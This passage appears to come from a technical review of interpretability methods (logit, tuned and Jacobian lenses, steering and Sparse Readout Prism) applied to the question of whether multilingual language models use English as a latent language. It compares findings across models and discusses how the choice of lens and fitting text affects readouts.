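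The difference between content words and grammatical words is evidence against the idea that the model drafts a whole English sentence and then translates it, because a draft would also contain "the" and "of". But grammatical words often have no one-word equivalent (French *du* can mean "of the" or "some"), so a dictionary check may miss them, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks.

English grammatical words can also make up much of a readout. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) measured their probability when a model translated from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. They had 1.2% of the probability at layer 16, 47% at layer 22 and 3% by layer 33. When the target was Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed at 5% to 10% until layer 23 and reached 97% by layer 33. The study interprets these results as evidence that the model defaults to English and other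 well-resourced Latin-script languages in its middle layers, before it commits to the target language. The prompts were partly English, so some of this signal may come from the source language. Still, the results show that a readout can shift towards English without naming any concept.

A match between an English token and a foreign word may also be less direct than it seems. In one of Schut and colleagues' examples, Llama-3.1 wrote a Dutch sentence containing *kweken* ("to grow"), and "growing" appeared in the readouts several tokens before the verb, so it was not a translation of the token the model was about to produce.

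To find out whether English representations influence the output, Schut and colleagues used steering. They computed a topic vector from the difference between hidden states for contrasting texts, for example about love and hate, and added it to the model's hidden states as it wrote:

h ← h + γv

Here v is the topic vector and γ sets its strength. A second vector pushed the output towards the desired language. The data covered 72 target words in five languages, and a trial succeeded if the sentence was coherent and contained the target word. Vectors computed from English text worked better than vectors computed from text in the output language. Schut and colleagues argued that all languages should have worked about equally well if the space were language-neutral. Alternatively, the space may be neutral but English text may yield a cleaner vector for the same topic because the models were trained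 on more English.

They also posed a question about a country's capital in two languages and mixed the hidden states. Accuracy on the mixtures was generally between the accuracies for the two languages, which suggests that the fact and the language are partly separable. When one of the languages was English, the models tended to answer in English.

A similar steering experiment produced no clear English advantage. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, added the difference between "Good" and "Bad" to Llama-3's hidden states while it continued Spanish and Chinese texts, then repeated the test with the equivalent words in each text's own language. They judged English similarly effective. With Spanish text, English words raised the average sentiment score from 0.143 to 0.159, and Spanish words raised it to 0.175. With Chinese text, the Chinese words lowered the score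 instead of raising it. Every shift was smaller than the standard deviation across ten runs, so the experiment is too noisy to settle whether English has an advantage.

### Code, images and sound

The steering test was part of a larger project by Wu and colleagues. They borrowed the idea of a semantic hub from neuroscience, where one theory holds that the brain combines information from sight, hearing and other sources in a common region. They proposed that language models likewise place inputs with similar meanings close together in a shared space, whatever form the inputs take, and that this space is easiest to interpret through the model's dominant language.

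They compared the hidden states of 5,260 English sentences with those of their Chinese translations. Translated pairs were most alike in the middle layers, where their cosine similarity rose above 0.8, and mismatched pairs were less alike. When Llama-3 was given Chinese Wikipedia text, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word from about layer 17 until layer 31.

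Computer code gave a similar result. At 6,923 commas in Python lists, Llama-2's middle layers gave more probability to "and" than to the item that came next, as if the list were an English sentence. When the model was about to fill in a function's argument, the readouts favoured the name of the argument's role, such as "start" or "end", even though that name usually didn't appear in the prompt.

The researchers showed the vision-language model LLaVA squares of a single colour. In some intermediate layers, the colour's name was the top token in the whole vocabulary more than 20% of the time. The audio model SALMONN gave words from a clip's own label more probability than words from another clip's label, but both probabilities were well under 0.1%. Developers usually build such systems on top of a text model and train them to describe pictures or sounds in words, so some closeness between their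 hidden states and words is to be expected.

The interventions on code and images are more informative, because Wu and colleagues made their steering vectors directly from rows of the unembedding matrix. They subtracted the row for "end" from the row for "start" and added the result to Llama-2's state at layer 17, just after the opening bracket of a call to Python's `range` function. This converted up to 67% of 159 one-argument calls to the two-argument form, which includes a starting value. They also showed the model Chameleon two colours and replaced the hidden states of one with a direction built from the name of a third. At the best layer, the model reported the new colour and still named the untouched one correctly in more than 80% of 48 cases. Later layers can therefore use a vocabulary direction inserted midway through the model, but the experiments do not show that the model normally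 relies on that direction.

### Models trained on other mixtures of languages

If English leads because it dominates the training data, another language should lead in a model trained mainly on that language. Wu and colleagues found this in Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese. When it processed English text, its intermediate readouts leaned towards Chinese and became English only in the final layers. BLOOM, whose training data is spread more evenly across languages, had no leading language in its middle layers, where the top tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Sentences and their translations still had similar hidden states in those layers, so a model can represent different languages similarly even when its readout can't be assigned to a language.

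Japanese offers a more gradual comparison. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, ran translation, repetition and cloze tasks with 166 words on three models of 13 billion parameters each:

| Model | Training data | Vocabulary size | Latent language when writing Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | 32,000 | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2, then 100 billion more tokens, 90% Japanese | 43,176 | English and Japanese |
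| LLM-jp | English and Japanese in equal parts | 96,867 | mostly Japanese |

In LLM-jp, English almost disappeared from the intermediate layers during Japanese repetition and cloze tasks. The dominant latent language was Japanese when the target language was Chinese, but English when it was French, in each case whichever of the model's two main languages was closer to the target.

In the table, the vocabulary also grows with the share of Japanese, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training data from that of the tokenizer. The tokenizer affects the results because Zhong and colleagues scored words of several tokens by feeding the correct first token to the model, reading the probability of the second, and multiplying the two probabilities. A Japanese word split into two tokens, each with a probability of 60%, scores 36%, while an English word with its own token at 60% scores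 60%. A tokenizer with more whole Japanese words will make a model look more Japanese even if its hidden states are the same.

*What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to models for Chinese, French and Arabic. English-centred models given more training in another language still mostly favoured English in the middle layers. Models trained from scratch on a balanced mixture mostly favoured their own language. The French model Lucie sometimes favoured English words, probably because some of the English answers were also French words.

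The same study tested whether the latent language brings cultural assumptions with it by asking about "our country" in different languages. When Llama-2 was asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", its intermediate layers favoured English. Japanese became a candidate in later layers, but the final answer was English. Swallow and LLM-jp reached the right answer much earlier. The test had only 49 questions. In this example, "English" is also the answer Llama-2 gave, so its presence in a readout reflects which country the model links to "our country" and is weak evidence about the language of the hidden state.

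Aya-23, which Cohere trained on a balanced mixture of 23 languages, falls between these cases. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared its 8-billion-parameter version with Llama-3.1-8B and a Chinese adaptation of Llama-2 on 54 translation tasks. When Aya translated from English to Chinese, several languages were active in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. English still had the highest probability, but it was also the source language, so this example cannot show whether Aya would use English if the input contained none. Across all the tasks, the output language influenced the readouts more than the input language did.

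Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, removed that difficulty by excluding English as a source and target. In Llama-2-7B, the English word often kept a high probability across the layers. This happened less in Aya-23-8B and even less in Apertus-8B, which is more multilingual still, with the target language's probability rising earlier. Schut and colleagues found the same order in larger models.

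Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More from Less*, applied the logit lens to Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and found no English output in its intermediate layers, while Mistral-7B produced English before answering in Chinese, Japanese or Russian. Qwen1.5's training data was largely English and Chinese. The paper reports the Qwen result in a single sentence, without numbers or a model size, so the result needs confirmation. Most of the other evidence does fit what *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies, that the composition of the training data determines the pivot language.

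### Larger models and agreement between languages

Size has an effect of its own. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave multiple-choice questions in many languages to three sizes each of Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. At every fourth layer they compared the probability of the answers as written in the prompt's language with that of their English translations:

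language ratio = log [p(answers in the prompt's language) / p(answers in English)]

A positive ratio means the readout favours the prompt's language. In the smaller models, including Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Qwen2.5-3B, the ratio turned negative in the middle layers and rose again near the top, as it did in Llama-2. Larger models gave more weight to the prompt's language. In Gemma 2 27B, that language outweighed English from layer 22 onwards.

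Lim and colleagues found a drawback to this in how consistently models answer across languages. They measured consistency by ranking the answer choices in each language and correlating the rankings. Larger models were more accurate than small ones, but their answers were hardly more consistent across languages. Languages with a higher ratio also tended to be less consistent with the others. On the reading test Belebele, which covers 122 languages, the correlation between the ratio and consistency was −0.4 for Qwen2.5-3B, −0.2 for the 7B model and zero for the 32B model. On a test of common sense in ten languages, it was −0.9 for all three. Lim and colleagues concluded that a model shares less knowledge between languages when it works in a separate region for each, and that large models partly make up for this by storing the knowledge several times.

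Scarce training data might be a simpler explanation for the correlation, since it could produce both a high ratio and low consistency. Like Zhong and colleagues, the researchers fed each answer to the model piece by piece, but they then adjusted for length. When the tokenizer breaks a language's words into many fragments, the later fragments are easy to guess from the earlier ones, which raises the average. The model often performs poorly in these languages anyway. *Copy First, Translate Later* (Körner, Matveev and colleagues, 2026) lists this dependence on length and tokenization among the limitations of its own readouts.

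Steering offers a more direct test. Lim and colleagues averaged the difference between the hidden states for English questions and for the same questions in another language, then added it to the state at the end of new prompts. Gemma 2 2B became more accurate, and its answers agreed more with those it gave in English. Subtracting the difference made its answers worse. The method helped larger models less, and on two of the three tests Qwen2.5-32B seemed to gain consistency but lose accuracy. An English-like state therefore helps small models answer questions in other languages. Lim and colleagues warn that moving the state closer to English also risks introducing English cultural assumptions.

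### Three explanations for the English words

The experiments leave three explanations open. The model may translate its input into English, work on the English version and translate the result back. It may work in a space that all its languages share, with English words nearest to it. Or the English may be mostly an artefact of the output vocabulary, which has more whole-word tokens for English and may favour English in other ways. They agree on the basic finding of English words in the middle layers but differ on other points:

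| Possible observation | Translation through English | Shared space nearest to English | Artefact of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading language changes with the training mixture | only if the model translates through another language instead | expected | expected if the tokens or their rows change too |
| Translated sentences have similar hidden states | expected | expected | no prediction |
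| Grammatical words pass through English too | expected if the model translates whole sentences | not expected | depends on the tokens |
| English recedes once another language has whole-word tokens | not expected | not expected | expected |
| Methods that ignore the vocabulary find less English | not expected | possible | expected |
| English ambiguities cause mistakes between two other languages | expected | not expected | not expected |

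BLOOM and LLM-jp both count against translation through English as a general account. BLOOM's languages share representations without an English phase, and LLM-jp can write Japanese with almost no English in its readouts. Translation could still occur in a model as dominated by English as Llama-2, but similarity to English isn't enough to establish it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that in R1-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason step by step, the hidden states for well-resourced languages were the most similar to those for English, and interpreted this as an English-centred path of reasoning. But if French and German states both resemble English ones, they probably resemble each other too, so a comparison with English alone cannot show that English is at the centre.

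Evidence from a model whose training is fully known supports the shared-space explanation. Körner and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages, with half of the text in English, and followed 100 concepts through its 24 layers. For each concept, the scores of the corresponding words in all nine languages moved together through most of the model. They separated only in the top third, where the model settled on the output language. If the model had gone through a literal English stage, the English word should have been clearly ahead before the others rose. The researchers caution that the scores also reflect the unembedding matrix's biases towards particular scripts.

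The artefact explanation rests on that caution. The results for Chinese repetition fit it, since English no longer led in the one language where every word had its own token. English still led on the same Chinese words in translation and cloze tasks, however, so missing tokens cannot explain all of its lead. Bayazit and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the artefact explanation. They found that the logit lens assigned more probability to English than a representation probe did on the same hidden states, so at least some of the English depends on the method of reading. The interventions with colour names are evidence against the explanation, because a direction that existed only in the readout should not have changed a model's answers about a picture.

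A shared space and an artefact are also hard to tell apart. In the example with the state (3, 0, 0), "big" ranked first because of its row in the unembedding matrix, while the state contained nothing English. One researcher could call this a concept space that lies near English, and another could call the same numbers an artefact. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train two models on the same text with different tokenizers and see whether the latent language changes.

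The hypothesis that the model translates through English is easier to test, because it predicts particular mistakes. The French word *rive* means the bank of a river, which in Spanish is *orilla*. A model that passed through the English word "bank" and kept only that word would sometimes answer *banco*, which means a financial bank. A model that carried over the concept should not make this mistake, even if "bank" were the top token in every middle layer.

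## Choosing a lens: direct, tuned or Jacobian

Most of the experiments on latent language used the logit lens. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens first transform the hidden state, to make up for what the remaining layers would have done to it. One formula covers all three methods:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(T h + b))

Here T is a matrix that converts the hidden state h into the final layer's coordinates, and b is a constant vector. The logit lens leaves the state unchanged, so its T is the identity matrix and its b is zero. The tuned and Jacobian lenses are fitted lenses, whose T is estimated from a collection of text.

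All three lenses use the same unembedding matrix W_U, so a fitted lens keeps any advantage that English tokens get from having longer rows in that matrix. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic invited, raises the possibility that such an advantage contributes to English readouts.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to repair two faults they had found in the logit lens. A learned constant b stands in for the average amount that later layers add, and a learned matrix A corrects for the changing distribution of hidden states from layer to layer:

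tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

Each layer has its own A and b. Training starts from the logit lens, with A as the identity, and adjusts A and b to bring the lens's token probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The mismatch is measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The target is the model's own prediction, not the word that came next in the text, so the lens can't reduce the divergence by learning facts about language that the model has not learned.

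Belrose and colleagues trained each tuned lens for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens, or about 65 million in total. Where they could, they used text held out from the model's training data. Training a full set of lenses took less than an hour on eight GPUs. The tuned lenses were far less biased towards particular tokens than the logit lens, and they gave sensible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens had failed.

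"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also checked whether the lens relies on information that the model uses. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the paper identified the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states. Directions with larger effects on the lens tended to have larger effects on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and none had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

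This is good evidence that the tuned lens predicts the output from the right information. But a lens trained to predict the output can be a poor choice for an analyst who wants to know what the model computes on the way to that output.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how the final state changes when the intermediate state changes very slightly. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rise in coordinate i of the final state for each unit rise in coordinate j of the intermediate state. The Anthropic researchers computed these matrices by backpropagation, the procedure that traces a network's output back through its layers, and averaged them:

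J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t)

The average runs over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to pretraining data. Within each sequence it covers every position t and every position t′ from t onwards. The lens then applies the matrix before the usual last step:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

If J is the identity matrix, J h equals h and the formula becomes the logit lens. At a token's own position, the derivative of the final state with respect to h is the identity plus ∂F/∂h, where F now stands for everything the remaining layers add. The logit lens therefore leaves out ∂F/∂h.

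In the three-axis example of mismatched coordinates, the logit lens returned 大 because an early layer stored the state (3, 0.5, 0.2) as (0.2, 0.5, 3). If the later layers swap the first and last coordinates back, J is the matrix that makes this swap. Multiplying the stored state h by J gives (3, 0.5, 0.2), and "big" comes first again.

Including later positions lets the lens pick up words that the model may use soon but not immediately. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Models look up facts about Jordan as soon as they have read his name, when "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but could plausibly appear a few words later. According to the review, versions of the lens restricted to a single position only mildly outperformed the logit lens in Anthropic's tests, so most of the measured gain comes from the later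 positions.

Averaging cancels effects that vary with context. If a direction raises the score of "bank" by 2 in half of the texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero, however much the model relies on it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) derives the general rule that the lens favours directions whose effects on the output are large and consistent across positions and contexts. Such directions may account for any share of the variation in the hidden states, however small or large, so the lens can give a clean readout of a state that mostly contains other things. In the Claude models that Anthropic studied, a combination of up to about 25 Jacobian-lens directions typically accounted for a small part of that variation, and never more than 10%.

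The average also mixes different kinds of effect. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that a few pairs of positions contribute most of the Jacobians' total size. Some of these pairs capture a token's effect on the output at its own position, and others involve a few particular positions in the text. The paper treats the remaining pairs as noise and proposes leaving them out of the average.

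### Comparing the three lenses

In one of Anthropic's comparisons, the model had to identify Mars as an unstated step and then give its colour. The Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but before about 58% of the model's depth it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, and at some layers it ranked "Mars" below predictions of the output. The researchers describe the tuned lens as skipping ahead to the output.

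A small example shows why the two fitted lenses differ. Suppose one coordinate of the intermediate state stands for Mars and is always either 0 or 3. A later layer adds 5 to the "red" coordinate whenever the Mars coordinate is above 2. Across many texts, a Mars value of 3 goes with a red value of 5, so the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 5/3, and a lens trained to match the output will map Mars to "red". The derivative of the red coordinate with respect to the Mars coordinate is zero, because raising the Mars coordinate from 3 to 3.01 does not change the amount the later layer adds. The Jacobian lens would therefore return "Mars", provided that coordinate itself reaches the final layer. Real layers respond more gradually, so the two lenses differ less sharply.

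A broader test used six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. In all six sets, the Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the logit and tuned lenses did. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations but substantial for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and spelling errors. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost none of the concepts in the word-association and poetry sets, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

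On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses. Swapping one concept's direction for another's, which the next section examines, worked better with the Jacobian lens too.

The ranking reverses when the lenses are judged by how well they match the model's final prediction. The tuned lens matched it best at every depth, while the Jacobian lens did worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the model. The tuned lens is therefore the better choice for finding when a model reaches its final prediction, and the Jacobian lens is better for finding unstated intermediate steps.

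Early layers are hard to read with any of the three lenses. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, no two lenses gave matching readouts. The tuned lens's matrix A was close to the identity there, and its better predictions came almost entirely from the constant b. Since b is the same for every input, the readout was nearly the same too. If a tuned lens returns plausible words at an early layer, the analyst should check whether it returns the same words for an unrelated prompt.

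The best independent evidence on these comparisons is mixed. For *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the reviewer and two students used 25 texts to fit a Jacobian lens to Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and wrote new test prompts. They reproduced the results for multilingual prompts and spelling errors. On two-step questions, swapping the final answers worked better than swapping the intermediate concepts, perhaps because the questions were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which the reviewer attributes to possible mistakes in the replication or to the weaker model.

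None of the three lenses handles words that span several tokens. When the intermediate concept was photosynthesis, the Jacobian lens could return only "phot". Anthropic's researchers therefore built a template lens, which has one direction for each word in a chosen list. To find a word's direction, they had Claude write short passages that stop just before the word would appear. They averaged the model's hidden states at the end of the passages, subtracted the average for all other words, and corrected for the usual spread of the states. The template lens ranked "photosynthesis" first. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the answer instead of the intermediate concept, and it returned a few words for many texts where they were irrelevant.

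### How the fitting text affects the language

A fitted lens also depends on the text it was fitted on. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this corpus conditionality in *Sparse Readout Prism*. They fitted Jacobian lenses to the same model on web text in different languages and applied them to identical hidden states, so any difference between the readouts had to come from the lenses.

The researchers tested Mistral's Ministral-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. For the main comparison, they fitted each lens on 100 texts in one language and read the last position of 80 prompts at four layers. On Ministral, they fitted two lenses per language on separate sets of texts, which showed how much the readouts change when only the sample of text changes. The table gives the share of prompts on which two lenses had different top tokens. Each column heading lists the Ministral layer first.

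| Model and lenses compared | Layer 22 / 21 | Layer 26 / 24 | Layer 28 / 26 | Layer 31 / 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, English and Chinese | 100% | 85% | 66–70% | 64–65% |
| Ministral, English and English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral, Chinese and Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen, English and German | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |

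The Ministral results are the stronger evidence, because refitting in the same language changed the top token on at most 10% of prompts. The Qwen comparison lacks this baseline because it had only one lens per language. However, it shows that the effect also occurs between languages that share a script, since English and German lenses often disagreed even after the researchers excluded related words with similar spellings. With 300 texts per lens instead of 100, the disagreement rates hardly changed, reaching 87% for English and German at the earliest layer.

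A lens similar to the tuned lens behaved the same way. He and colleagues used ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) to fit a linear map from intermediate to final states. On Qwen, the English and Chinese versions differed on 24% to 94% of prompts, depending on the layer. The choice of method mattered about as much as the choice of language. An English Jacobian lens and an English ridge lens had different top tokens on 49% to 92% of prompts.

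Two lenses can give different top tokens in the same language, so the researchers also compared the tokens' scripts. For 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most common script across the layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This happened less often with 300 texts per lens. It never happened on control prompts whose answers were digits or names with the same token in both languages.

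The three-axis model suggests how this can happen. Suppose that for each unit of largeness, the later layers add 0.2 units of English in English text and 0.2 units of Chinese in Chinese text. A hidden state of (3, 0, 0) has no English or Chinese component. The English-fitted lens turns it into (3, 0.6, 0), which gives "big" a logit of 3.6 and 大 a logit of 3. The Chinese-fitted lens turns it into (3, 0, 0.6), which swaps the two logits. Each lens makes the word in the language it was fitted on nearly twice as probable as the other word, and that difference comes entirely from the lens.

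Fitting one lens on both languages would not remove the problem, because its average Jacobian would be the mean of the two languages' average Jacobians, weighted by each language's share of the text. In the example, an even mixture produces a tie, and any other mixture favours the majority language.

### London or 伦敦

In one example, He and colleagues prompted Qwen3.5-9B in Chinese with "The capital of China is Beijing. The capital of the UK is". From the same hidden state at layer 26, the Jacobian lens fitted on English returned "London" and the one fitted on Chinese returned 伦敦, the Chinese name for London.

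An analyst with only the English lens could have reported an English intermediate step in a Chinese task, which is the usual evidence for an English pivot, while one with only the Chinese lens could have reported that the model was working in Chinese. The two readings agree only on the city. Neither lens is the correct one, and a Chinese prompt does not make the Chinese lens neutral.

The result bears directly on an example in Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which a prompt asks in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The Jacobian lens returned "big" and "bigger" before the model answered 大, and the researchers concluded that the model in some sense thinks in English. He and colleagues showed that the language of the tokens cannot support that conclusion alone, although they did not test Claude and so did not show that its English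 readout is an artefact. The Anthropic researchers also intervened on those English directions, which provides separate evidence.

The Llama-2 experiments used the logit lens, which is not fitted to any text, so the choice of fitting corpus cannot explain the English in their results. The logit lens is therefore a useful check on a fitted lens, at least in later layers, where it agrees closely with the Jacobian lens.

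The fitting text does not fully determine a readout's language. For the review's replication, the researchers fitted their lens on the Pile, a mostly English collection, and still found Chinese tokens when Qwen3.6-27B read English. After ambiguous lines such as "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break, the readout included 什么意思 ("what meaning") shortly before "song" or "poem". A single Chinese token can hold a phrase that English would split into several tokens, so 什么意思 may have appeared because it was the only single token for that concept.

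### Splitting a token's score into shared features

A list of top tokens shows "London" and 伦敦 as two unrelated entries, because each has its own row in the unembedding matrix. He and colleagues developed Sparse Readout Prism (SRP) to find out what such rows have in common. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix, where an ordinary one uses hidden states. Each token's row becomes a sum of a few shared directions:

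w = μ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + r

In this formula, w is the token's row, μ is the average row, each d is a feature direction that many tokens can share, and each z is that feature's weight in this row. Most of the weights are zero. The residual r is the part the features don't capture.

If s is the state that the lens passes to the unembedding matrix, the token's logit splits into the same parts:

logit = s·μ + z₁(s·d₁) + z₂(s·d₂) + … + s·r

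The three-axis example did this by hand, dividing the score of 3.5 for "big" into 3 points from largeness and 0.5 from English. The average row cancels out when one token's logit is subtracted from another's. Given the opening "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" 20.37 points above "insect". The features contributed 20.43 points, mostly through directions related to software defects, and the residual contributed −0.06.

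For each lens, the researchers found the dominant feature in the top token's score, the one with the largest contribution, positive or negative. In the London example, the same feature dominated the scores of "London" and 伦敦. Across all 80 prompts at that layer, the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens on 51% and the same dominant feature on 75%.

The 75% includes prompts on which both lenses returned the same token, where a shared feature is expected. He and colleagues also counted only the cases with different top tokens. Across all four layers, the same feature dominated both readings in 44% of these cases on Qwen and 60–61% on Ministral. Agreement was lowest at the earliest layer tested.

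The London pattern is common, but most of the disagreements on Qwen did not follow it. The lenses may still have shared other features. The researchers compared the full set of feature contributions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. Over all prompts and layers, similarity averaged about 0.70 between English and Chinese lenses, 0.98–0.99 between lenses refitted in the same language on Ministral, and below 0.10 between different concepts from the same kind of task. Changing the fitting language preserves most of the concept but alters how much weight the lens gives to each part of it.

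A shared feature does not always represent a shared concept. He et al. judged that 14 of the 99 feature labels they checked in their Qwen figures described the form of a token, such as its capitalisation or leading space. If such a feature dominates two scores, it provides little information about meaning.

### Errors and costs

SRP does not rebuild every score accurately. In tests by He and colleagues on six models, the features alone gave the difference between two logits the right sign and an error of less than half its size in 72% to 81% of cases. This was at least 8.9 percentage points more than the best simpler method for each model. The rate fell to 23% when the two tokens were nearly tied, so the method is weakest when an English word and its translation have nearly equal scores. An analyst should check that the residual is small compared with the logit difference being explained.

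Accuracy also varies with the model. Replacing the whole unembedding matrix with its reconstruction left the top token unchanged for 90% of states in Ministral-3-8B, but only 33% in Gemma-4-E2B. The training recipe may also favour English, because English passages determine which rows are sampled most often and which logits are preserved most carefully. He and colleagues learned the features separately from the lenses, but that doesn't make the features neutral between languages.

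Retraining the autoencoder gives different features. In three runs on Qwen3.5-2B with different random seeds, each run recovered 72–75% of the related tokens on which the other two agreed. The feature directions matched less well, and in the wider of two settings the closest matches had an average cosine similarity of only 0.31–0.34. A finding that one numbered feature dominated two scores therefore holds for one trained autoencoder, and another could divide those scores differently.

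SRP took 6 to 12 hours per model on one Nvidia A40 GPU. Jacobian lenses take more compute. Fitting one on 100 texts for Qwen3.5-9B took about 11 GPU-hours, so Anthropic's recipe of 1,000 texts would take about 110. Much smaller samples may be enough to find concepts, since Anthropic's lens outperformed both alternatives with as few as 10 texts. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) also found that a Jacobian-type lens for a vision-language model had nearly the same structure across layers with 100 prompts as with 1,000. More text makes the estimate more stable, but it cannot remove a bias that all of the text shares. To study latent language, an analyst with enough compute for 100 texts would do better to fit one lens on 50 English texts and another on 50 Chinese texts than to fit a single lens on 100 English texts.

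### What to record about a lens

Fitted lenses are now easy to download. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection covering eight models, shows how to document them. Each file records the model, the layer whose states the lens predicts, the number of opening tokens left out, the number of prompts, the dataset and the exact settings. The Jacobian lenses all use 25 texts from a sample of the Pile. A user can therefore see that a lens for a Chinese company's model was fitted on mostly English text, and can expect its readouts to lean towards English.

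The name of a dataset does not always show which languages a lens was fitted on. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used a Jacobian lens for Qwen3-8B to count words related to falsehood among the top ten tokens. The study gives the number of fitting texts (24), their maximum length (128 tokens) and the layers, but describes the texts only as generic chain-of-thought (written-out reasoning). The readouts mixed English and Chinese, so the word list has 15 English and 35 Chinese terms. If a lens fitted on different text returned 错误 where this one returned "wrong", the count would stay the same as long as both words were on the list. Stating the languages of the fitting texts would let a reader judge how much the balance between English and Chinese might shift with a different lens.

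Researchers who compare several models also have to report which text they used to train the lenses. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a new tuned lens for every model on the same 226 million tokens from six sources, so that differences in the text would not cause differences between models. The lenses worked about as well on held-out text from the same collection, which rules out simple memorisation but does not show how they would behave if fitted on another language.

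*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens to the base version of Olmo-3-7B and applied it to three later versions. This keeps the lens constant, but a changed readout could mean either that the model's states have changed or that the lens no longer fits them. Belrose and colleagues found little loss of fit when they moved a tuned lens from LLaMA-13B to Vicuna-13B, a version trained for chat, but this may not hold for other lenses and models. The Olmo study also checked how much its token ranks depended on the final decoding step, so a record of a readout should name the model version that supplied the normalisation and unembedding matrix.

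The most useful addition is a measure of how much the reading depends on the lens. For the London example, a short record could look like this:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B, with its own unembedding matrix |
| Hidden state | Layer 26, last position of a Chinese prompt |
| Lens | Jacobian |
| Fitting text | 100 English web texts from the C4 collection |
| Top token | "London" |
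| Top token after refitting on Chinese | 伦敦 |
| Different top tokens at this layer, English and Chinese lenses | 51% of 80 prompts |
| Different top tokens after refitting on other English texts | Not reported for this model |

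## Testing a readout with geometry and interventions

Refitting a lens, as He and colleagues did, shows how much a readout depends on the fitting text. It can't show which readout describes the model better, because every version passes the hidden state through the unembedding matrix. Two other checks don't depend on the token list. A representation probe assigns a language based on a hidden state's position in activation space. An intervention changes part of the hidden state and records the effect on the model's output.

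### Finding the nearest language

Hidden states from texts in the same language tend to lie near one another, so a researcher can ask which language's states a new one most resembles. Bayazit and colleagues did this with a Gaussian mixture, which describes each language's states as a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre and spread. They ran up to 100 prompts per language through a model, compressed the hidden states to the dimensions that held 98% of their variance, and fitted one cloud per language at every layer. For a new state h, the probability of a language is

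q(language) = density of that language's cloud at h / sum of the densities of all clouds at h

In the three-axis model, this reading can differ from the logit lens. Suppose that at some layer, Chinese prompts produce states centred on (3, 0.4, 0.3) and English prompts produce states centred on (3, 1.4, 0.1), with a standard deviation of 0.3 on every axis. The logit lens returned "big" for the state (3, 0.5, 0.2), but the probe assigns this state to Chinese with 99% probability, because it lies close to the Chinese centre and three standard deviations from the English one along the "English" axis. Both calculations are correct, since "big" scores slightly higher than 大 for this state, which also resembles the states that Chinese prompts produce.

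The probe's probabilities must add up to 100% over the languages on its list, so a high probability means only that the state is closer to one language's cloud than to the others. For example, the state (9, 0.5, 0.2) gets the same 99% for Chinese even though it is 20 standard deviations from both centres along the "large" axis. The clouds may reflect script, tokenization or subject matter as well as language. Bayazit and colleagues found similar patterns for science and humanities questions, which makes subject matter a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out script or tokenization.

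They compared the probe with vocabulary projection on up to 12 models and 27 languages. START(w) requires knowing the right answer in advance, so for ordinary text they generated short continuations from the intermediate states with the logit lens or a tuned lens. A separate program then identified the language of each continuation. They fitted the tuned lenses on equal amounts of text from 27 languages, so English did not dominate the fit.

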